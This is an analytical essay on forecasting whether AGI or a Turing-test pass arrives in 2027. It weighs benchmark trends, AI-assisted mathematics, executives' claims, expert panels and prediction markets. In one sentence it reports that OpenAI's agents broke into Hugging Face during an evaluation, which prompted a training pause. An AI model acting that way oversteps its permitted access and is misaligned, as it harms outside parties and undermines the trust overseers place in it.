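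The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares two estimates of the pace of AI progress. Epoch estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean one every 3.7 months, close to METR's figure. This agreement shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence, because both measures track the same models on similar tasks.

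The index also has no score that means "human-level". *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data can usually rank two models but can't show how much better one is. A five-point gain might make no practical difference, or it might let a system do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

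Faster growth in the index would matter more than its level. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

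If AI research is speeding itself up, assuming a constant doubling time makes the forecast too late. Halving the doubling time from 3.6 to 1.8 months would move the central date from May 2028 to July 2027. That is probably too early, because the 3.6-month figure already includes some of the faster models of 2026.

There are other reasons for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam thinks much of the speed-up came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and laboratories can train directly on the marks.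 It warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The system enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. People can solve all the environments. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%.

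By September, ARC Prize had measured two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model got 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the test. It got 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. AGI Society says Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Both scores are valid. The 62.7% allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software around it. The second is closer to what a Turing test would measure, because the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet don't require a neutral harness. The 37-point gap also shows how much a system's score can drop when it can't keep track of its earlier reasoning.

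This benchmark bears more directly on general intelligence than most, since a system can't do well by recalling facts. The rise in six months is a good reason to doubt the claim that language models could never handle unfamiliar problems. However, ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its reason is that the puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action always has the same effect. A hostile judge in a Turing test is much less predictable.

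### The mathematics results of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

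Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement, and separate programs checked the proof. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof.

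The proof has since been cut to about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) credits Luke Sernau and collaborators with the shorter version and reports that it has also passed several independent checks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits Anthropic, which he says used Claude.

The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version. Peer review is not yet complete, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that nobody fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

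Other announcements from the same month are less secure:

| Claim | Who made it | What others have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | Lean and Mathlib organisations certified statement and proof |
| VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, differ | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Lean accepts the proofs; in Anthropic's case only AI readers judged whether the formal statement matches the claim |
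| A way to define the Standard Model of physics on a grid | Nathaniel Craig with GPT-6 Astra | Lean code exists for parts; Craig calls it an answer "in principle" |
| A quantum theory of gravity | Venkatesa Chandrasekaran with GPT-6 Astra | Nobody has verified it, and physicists dispute it |

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. It also weakens one part of Demis Hassabis' strict definition of AGI, which demands the abilities of the best humans. But Alpöge chose the approach, which adapted a 1969 proof of a similar result, and Claude made technical advances that he says "far outpaced" him. An AI that needs a specialist to choose its approach falls short of a mathematician who can choose her own problems. More importantly for 2027, mathematics in Lean is the extreme case of a field in which a computer can check the answer, and no program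 can do this for most human work or for a conversation.

### What present systems still lack

The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists continual learning, memory and consistency as gaps Hassabis has named. Today's models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge after a new experience, can lose track of details over long conversations, and still make basic logical mistakes despite solving very hard problems.

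How much these gaps matter depends on the question being forecast. A system that can't learn on the job would struggle to replace an employee for a year, but in a two-hour Turing test it only has to remember two hours of conversation. Inconsistency is a bigger problem in the test, because a single mistake can show the judge that it's a machine.

Ethan Mollick found gaps in taste and judgement when he tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game in which the player rang bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but never found one on its own. A research paper it wrote ran to 182 pages because it added a new analysis for every criticism and cut nothing. It also produced a plausible business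 plan, but Mollick stopped the experiment before learning whether it could run a business.

He admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell an AI's weakness from his own failure to specify what he wanted. Still, his examples fit METR's finding that models do worse when a task calls for judgement. The three measures also leave out physical work. This is irrelevant to a text-only Turing test, but Metaculus' "general AI" question requires the system to assemble a model car.

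### What could slow a single year

Trends over several years smooth out delays that can determine whether a system appears within a given year. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because of safety concerns. The interruption was short, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). It had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

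A three-month pause delays progress by less than one doubling of the time horizon, so it hardly affects a forecast for 2035, but it could decide one for 2027. In the extrapolation, it would move the date for reaching the target of three months' work from October 2027 to January 2028, changing the answer for 2027 from yes to no. Longer pauses are also possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose it.

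Shelving a release doesn't necessarily stop research. METR found that Anthropic had trained several unreleased models between July and October 2026. A pause in releases would therefore delay a public Turing test more than it would delay the development of a system that could pass one.

A shortage of electricity or chips would slow progress more gradually, by lengthening the doubling time. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 5 months, the horizon would reach three months' work in March 2028 instead of October 2027. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in that conclusion. Forecasts should include some chance of a delay.

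### A rule for updating

The rule is to raise the estimate only when the result would have been much less likely if AGI were still many years away. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works for someone starting from 0.55%.

| Result | Probability if AGI is less than a year away | Probability if it is further off | Likelihood ratio | 0.55% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
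| Another benchmark reaches its ceiling | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.65% |
| Time horizons keep doubling on schedule | 85% | 65% | 1.3 | 0.72% |
| Models match people on METR's judgement tasks | 60% | 15% | 4 | 2.2% |
| A model passes an hour-long test against expert judges and foils | 50% | 5% | 10 | 5.2% |

A forecaster can't just multiply the ratios, because a single better model could raise the time horizon, the ECI and several benchmark scores at once. Updating separately on each would count the same improvement several times.

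Forecasters should also update little on progress they already expected. Cotra's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were a 24-hour time horizon and an ECI of 169, but she gave only a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every domain by then. An ECI of 167 in September was roughly what she expected, so it gives her little reason to change her mind about AGI. A time horizon of about 40 hours is near the top of her range, so it justifies a modest update. The mathematics results do too, because she thought AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics journal.

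A one-year estimate should rise most when AI succeeds at tasks that laboratories can't easily train it on with automatic grading, such as running a business for months without help, learning a new job from experience, or noticing its own errors of taste. For the Turing-test question, the result of an hour-long test with expert judges would be more informative than any number of programming scores.

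When a benchmark is saturated, meaning that systems score close to the maximum, their scores don't show how much further they could go or how much human ability lies beyond the test. The maximum only reflects where the designers stopped adding harder problems. Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, which are the easiest for laboratories to train on. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models had passed human scores on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

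## Weighing predictions that it is near and claims that it has arrived

Benchmark trends are consistent with AGI arriving in 2027 but don't show that it is likely, so forecasters also consider what well-informed people expect. In the second half of 2026, several leaders of AI companies predicted AGI within about three years, and a few said it had already arrived.

### The statements of 2026

Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August for the *TIME* article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), Sam Altman said that before the end of 2026 the company would have a system he would consider AGI. He added that the ability to invent new things, which isn't part of OpenAI's definition, was especially close to what he means by AGI. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way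 to AGI, although there is no agreed way to measure this. Altman's prediction has a clear deadline, but outsiders can't easily check it, because OpenAI doesn't have to release the system and Altman decides whether it qualifies.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the next day, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. AGI Society also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in the interview he praised Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with a test, but "most people's threshold" is too vague to test.

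A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post congratulating OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*.

Demis Hassabis still places AGI in the future, but he has brought his date forward quickly. In January 2026 he expected it in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. Marcus reports in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that in the spring he told an audience at Stanford it might come in 2030, plus or minus a year. By October he was saying 2028 or 2029, and told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (quoted in Tom's Guide). It isn't clear whether he was still using his very strict definition from January, so a looser definition could explain part of the change.

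Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is the only one of these people to have given a probability. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (The Decoder, December 2025) reports that he gave a 50% chance by 2028 to *minimal* AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected *full* AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

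In September 2026, Legg repeated his 50% estimate and said it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He raised the estimate to 65% after the mathematics and physics announcements of November, Inc. Russia reports.

A probability "by 2028" still has to be converted into one for 2027. If Legg means the end of 2028, his 65% covers about two years. With the same one-year probability h in each,

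(1 − h)² = 0.35

and h is about 41%. If he thinks AGI is twice as likely in the second year as in the first, h for 2027 falls to about 26%. But "by 2028" can also mean before 2028 begins, in which case nearly all of the 65% belongs to 2027. A forecaster who wants to use his number should therefore treat it as anything from 26% to 65%, and only for minimal AGI.

Elon Musk made the boldest claim. On 22 November he wrote on X, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, points out that he didn't name a model or offer any evidence, although the day before he had described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a feat of superintelligence.

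### Why people expect it soon

Some of these people are extrapolating from trends. Legg became interested in AGI in 2001 after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a Chinese report from October 2023. He took from the book the ideas that computing power would grow exponentially for at least a few decades and that the amount of data in the world would too. At the end of 2011 he published a forecast giving human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, and he kept to it for almost fifteen years.

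The unchanged forecast is a little misleading, because the same probability implies a higher chance per year as the deadline gets closer. In late 2011, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 was equivalent to about 4% a year for 17 years. By September 2026, with two and a quarter years left, it required about 26% a year. Someone who had kept to 4% a year would by then have forecast a 9% chance. Legg must have seen a good deal of evidence for AGI by 2028 over those years, unless minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

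Some predictions come from insiders who know about systems that the public hasn't seen. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman claimed to have "line of sight to much better models coming this year". Astra came out five months later, so he was right about that. In August OpenAI showed *TIME* 16 AI agents dividing up a research-level mathematics problem and assembling a possible proof. Insiders can probably foresee the next few months better than anyone else, but this advantage fades towards the end of 2027, when the important models may be ones that nobody has trained yet. Seeing a model early also doesn't help anyone decide whether to call it AGI.

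Looser definitions bring the date forward too. In January Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman had called AGI "underdefined" and wished everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" it. Hassabis disagreed, and said nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. The effect can be large. Legg gives dates three to six years apart for his two definitions, though his beliefs about the technology are the same for both. Using a looser definition is not dishonest as long as the speaker says which one applies.

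A prediction can also be a warning. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This is reasonable, because a government may need to prepare for an event with a 10% chance of happening. But "it's soon" could then mean anything from a 10% to a 90% probability, so a forecaster can learn more from a number such as Legg's.

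The claim also has commercial value for Nvidia. Huang mentioned in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more would be "coming online next". UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports the claim alongside Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $96 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres. In March, OpenAI called Nvidia's chips the foundation of its infrastructure. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, an opinion piece, says the post reads like an attempt to sell processors. It adds that Huang had announced AGI before and had recently called the term practically meaningless.

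A financial interest doesn't show that a speaker is insincere. People who believe that AGI is near have a good reason to found or join a company trying to build it, so the belief may come first, as it did for Legg, who became interested nine years before DeepMind existed. Executives also sometimes try to lower expectations. Fortune (2025) reports that in January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman told enthusiasts to lower their expectations, though he had written earlier that month that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The proof that Musk praised in November was by a mathematician at Anthropic, which competes with his own AI company.

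Sceptics have interests too. Legg works for a competitor of OpenAI, and his employer would gain little from agreeing that OpenAI had reached AGI first. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, would lose some of his reputation if these models turned out to be enough for AGI.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

After the claims by Brockman and Huang, AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. For both tests, AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed aspects of intelligence. The launch therefore added no evidence that Astra can pass a Turing test beyond what short tests of older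 models had already shown.

AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. This matters for Metaculus' longer questions, which require a single unified system to meet every condition.

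The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra an AGI, even though the model had just achieved a nearly perfect score on the foundation's benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the standard harness, where the model has to decide which notes to keep. Astra hasn't met that condition, since it got its near-perfect score only with the harness that preserves the model's reasoning. A defender of Astra could reply that this harness makes the comparison fairer, because a human player remembers her earlier reasoning.

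Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a piece on where AI would be at the end of 2027. The two agreed that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus judged in September, before the mathematics results of November, that Astra could do one or two. Huang's supporters might score the tasks differently, but both sides would be using the same list.

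Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a research goal when it was unfashionable, had tried the model. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could have done on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. Comparing the model with himself sets a demanding standard, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can would be well above the typical adult.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, replied to Musk's claim in November. He observed that we supposedly have superintelligence but still have no car that can drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots still can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training. This is a good reply to Musk, because a superintelligence should surpass people by a wide margin. It also counts against any claim that AGI has arrived as Hassabis defined it in January,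 because his definition includes physical intelligence. But it doesn't show that a machine would fail a text-based Turing test, because the judge can't test driving or other physical skills.

These people mostly agree about what Astra can do but disagree about whether AGI requires creativity, physical skill or efficient learning, and further measurement of Astra would not settle that. Forecasters can ignore the dispute if their question has written criteria. Nobody has shown whether Astra would meet the criteria of the long Turing tests.

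### The record of dated predictions

Predictions with a date can be compared with what happened. The table lists some well-known ones.

| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing | By about 2000, average judges will be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes | Clearly true only in the 2020s |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Still false 41 years after the deadline |
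| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | A computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Within five years, AI will do better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and still do |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | 2025 ended without such a system |
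| 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Not true of the industry by the deadline |

We can't estimate how often such predictions fail from a list like this, because people remember spectacular errors more than dull successes. But the list does show that experts make these errors too, since Simon and Hinton knew as much about AI as anyone when they made their predictions.

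The misses also differ in size. AI's share of programming has kept growing since Amodei's deadline passed, so he seems to have been right about the direction but too early on the date. Simon's timeline was too short by a factor of at least three. Even the smaller kind of error matters when forecasting a particular year, because being a year early makes the forecast wrong.

Another pattern is that the predicted date keeps moving later. In 2023 Amodei expected something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and about 20 months later he still expected it in two to three years. Musk has promised fully self-driving Teslas "next year" or thereabouts for much of the past decade. If someone says "next year" every year, his prediction doesn't help us tell which year it will come true, even if he is eventually right.

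### Do the errors run in one direction?

If AGI has not arrived, every prediction of it whose deadline has passed was too early. We can't identify predictions that are too late until AGI exists, so this record doesn't show that predictions of AGI are always too early. If a machine meets the criteria in 2027, for example, everyone who predicted 2040 will have been wrong, but we can't see those errors today.

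The list of failed AGI predictions tells a forecaster little beyond the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, which the base rate already includes as 70 years without AGI. A forecaster who starts at half a percent and then lowers the figure because Simon and Musk were wrong is counting the same failures twice. The failures are a good reason to give little weight to the next confident prediction, but they don't make AGI itself less likely.

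Predictions about smaller milestones are more useful here, because they can turn out to be too early or too late. Those for radiology, programming and self-driving cars were too early. All three were predictions that AI would take over all or most of a job, which requires handling rare cases and fitting in with laws, customers and colleagues.

Forecasters also often underestimate AI progress when the task has a clear goal and a score. Hut predicted a century-long wait for a Go program, but it took 19 years. ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people to solve its puzzles, even once they could solve them. About six months after releasing the benchmark, it reported that Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person, and it described how its expectation had failed. Ajeya Cotra's doubts about whether AI could write a top mathematics paper by the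 end of 2026 now seem too cautious as well.

Hassabis' estimates suggest that some insiders have recently been too slow to move their forecasts earlier. The middle of his range moved from about 2033 to 2028 or 2029 in nine months. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to choose an earlier date later on, she already has a reason to choose it now. A few revisions in the same direction could come from a run of surprising news, but "updating nearer and nearer" describes a habit, and a forecaster might reasonably guess that Hassabis' next date will be earlier too.

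Insiders have tended to predict too early that AI would take over entire occupations, but both experts and outsiders have been too cautious about well-defined tests. A long Turing test has features of both. It has clear rules and a result, like Go, but laboratories can't practise for it against an automatic scorer, and the judges can ask about anything.

### What a statement is worth as evidence

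Likelihood ratios can be applied to statements as well as benchmark scores. Suppose an executive in Huang's position would announce the arrival of AGI with 80% probability if a system meeting the question's criteria were less than a year away, and with 50% probability if it were further off. These numbers are invented, but the second should be fairly high because Huang had made the same announcement before. The ratio is 1.6, which would raise a forecast of 0.55% to about 0.9%.

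Brockman's statements should not raise the probability by the same amount again, because he and Huang were reacting to the same launch, and Brockman reshared Huang's post with his own comment. Praise for one model from a dozen executives is little more evidence than praise from one or two.

Legg's revision is more informative because he has kept the same event and deadline for years and gave a number both times. Moving from 50% to 65% multiplies his odds by 1.86. Assuming he moved only because of the November results, he treated them as nearly twice as likely if minimal AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. This is a modest update for such impressive results, but it seems about right because people have independently checked only some of them. A forecaster who has already updated on those results shouldn't update again because Legg did.

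Statements about specific, non-public facts deserve the most weight. In April, Brockman said that much better models were coming that year. He could see them in development, and he was right. A statement like "We have a model that held a two-hour conversation with ten AI experts, and six of them took it for a person" would be far better evidence for a Turing-test question than "AGI has arrived", even from the same speaker.

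### If it may already have happened

Anyone who believes that AGI arrived in 2026 should put the probability that it first arrives in 2027 at zero. The table applies this to the people discussed above, taking each at their word and using their own definition of AGI.

| Speaker | Position | Probability that AGI first arrives in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | It arrived with the first large language models | Zero |
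| Jensen Huang | It arrived with Astra | Zero |
| Greg Brockman | The previous model, Astra or the next one | Close to zero |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI will have it by the end of 2026 | Close to zero |
| Shane Legg | 65% by 2028, for minimal AGI | 26% to 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | Low |
| Gary Marcus | Not this decade | Close to zero |

Brockman's row depends on what he meant by the next model, but OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so all three of his candidates were probably out before the end of the year. Only Legg gives 2027 a substantial chance. The most enthusiastic and the most sceptical people in the table give it nearly the same probability, for opposite reasons, so a low probability doesn't show that a forecaster is sceptical about AI. Averaging forecasts that use different definitions would be meaningless.

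News that makes AGI seem closer can raise the forecast for next year, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance (a) that an existing system already qualifies, and a 10% chance (h) that one will appear in 2027 if none does yet. Her forecast for 2027 is (1 − a) × h, or 8%. If Huang's claim persuades her to raise a to 50% and h stays at 10%, her forecast falls to 5%. But if Astra is good enough to make her wonder whether AGI is already here, she probably also thinks a slightly better model would remove all doubt, so h should rise too. Her forecast stays at 8% if h rises to 16%, and goes up if h rises further.

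For a question about the first official pass in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, a is zero, whatever Huang or Musk has announced. Their announcements could still matter indirectly by persuading someone to organise a test in 2027 that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

For a question about the first system *capable* of passing, *a* is above zero, because a successful test of Astra in 2027 would date the first capable system to 2026. Legg's own standard could instead delay the date. He would accept minimal AGI only after teams with full access to the system had searched for weaknesses for months and found none, so a system completed in the autumn of 2027 might not qualify until 2028.

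A question writer can avoid both surprises by stating whether a system that existed before 1 January 2027 can count and which event fixes the date. If the writer hasn't done this, the forecaster should estimate and record a and h separately, because she can't tell from their product alone which belief to revise when a test result comes in.

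## Reading a one-year probability from surveys, panels and markets

Published forecasts of AGI usually give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Converting a median into a probability for a single year, such as 2027, takes simple arithmetic and an assumption about how the chance changes over time. That assumption can affect the result as much as the median does.

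### From a median date to a yearly chance

The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year until AGI arrives. If the median is m years away, the probability of going m years without AGI is one half, so

(1 − h)ᵐ = ½ and h = 1 − ½^(1/m)

A median two years away gives 29% a year, five years away 13%, ten years away 6.7%, and 25 years away 2.7%.

Few forecasters actually believe in a constant chance. Someone who thinks researchers still need several breakthroughs will give next year a low probability and later years higher ones, so the formula overstates her forecast for next year. The estimates that Samotsvety published in January 2023 show how large the error can be, because each member gave several dates. If each date means the end of the year, two of them compare as follows:

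| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Yearly chance up to then | 50% chance by | Yearly chance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2028 | 1.8% | 2034 | 5.6% |
| F3 | 2027 | 2.1% | 2039 | 4.0% |

For F1, the yearly chance calculated from the median is three times the yearly chance the same person assigned to the early years. These forecasts are almost four years old, so they are more useful for showing how the probability varies across years than how high it is.

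The yearly chance can also fall over time. The forum post *Forecasting AGI* predicts a fall after 2029, because a longer wait would suggest that AGI is harder than people thought, and would give governments time to regulate it or agree on an international pause. Disagreement within a group also makes its average forecast fall as years pass without AGI. Suppose half of a group believes the chance is 30% each year and the other half believes it is 5%. Their average for the first year is 17.5%. After five years without AGI, the optimists' view has lost most of its credibility, and the average for the next year should be about 9.5%.

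### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). The results from April and May 2026 are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

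It would be a mistake to treat 2050 as the date of an even chance, since it applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall probability by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. (Multiplying medians from two questions is only an approximation.) The other dates convert in the same way:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall | Yearly chance since the previous date |
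|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The yearly chance averages about 2% from the date of the survey to 2050. It is probably lower for 2027, because the 20% chance by 2039 averages only 1.6% a year. If the yearly chance started at zero in spring 2026 and rose steadily, reaching the same cumulative 20% by 2039, the chance for 2027 would be only about 0.3%. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047, which works out to 2.3% a year.

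These figures describe the median expert, and the experts disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in 339 experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If five experts give 2027 probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.3%. Someone who has no idea which of the five is right should use the mean, so a conversion based on the median expert may be too low.

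The panel's record on shorter-term questions also suggests that it is too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about 6% a year. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, AI reached that milestone in the first full year. Events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen, but together with the time horizon, this one is a reason to raise the panel's figure somewhat. We shouldn't raise it far, because both surprises came from tasks that a computer can mark, and the panel's definition of AGI requires every kind of office work.

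The panel may also give its verdict after the technology appears, so a system that goes on sale in November 2027 might not count until 2028.

### Metaculus

The forecasts on Metaculus are much higher. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people put the first "general" AI system at 8 November 2030. That was four years away, so the formula gives 16% a year. In late July the median had been October 2032, which gives about 11%. News from the summer raised the implied forecast by about half. The October figure predates the mathematics results of November, so the median may have moved since.

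The quartiles allow a better estimate. The lower quartile was 26 March 2028, so the community gave a 25% chance to the 17 months ending on that date. If the chance is constant over that period, it is 18% a year. The same calculation gives 14% a year between the lower quartile and the median, and 11% a year between the median and the upper quartile (October 2036). We would expect this decline from a group whose members disagree. But if 5% of the community's probability was on dates that had already passed, the figure for 2027 would be 15% instead of 18%.

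For the "weakly general" system this problem is unavoidable. The median was 3 September 2027, but the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month *before* the date of the forecast. Applying the formula to the median alone gives 56% a year, which is far too high because it treats the whole 50% as if it lay in the future. Using the quartiles, and assuming a constant chance between each one and the next, gives

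- F at the end of 2026: 33%
- F at the end of 2027: 55%
- Probability that the date falls in 2027: 22%
- One-year probability if no system from 2026 or earlier qualifies: 22 / 67 = 33%

A quarter of the probability can fall on past dates because someone may later show that an existing model meets the criteria. Some users may also have left old forecasts unchanged. The site gives some users more weight than others, according to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, but this may not remove every outdated forecast.

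In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. Over the next 22 months, the median moved nine months later, although the expected wait still shrank from two years to ten months. A forecaster who looks only at the wait will see rapid progress and miss the later date, which suggests that the community was too optimistic.

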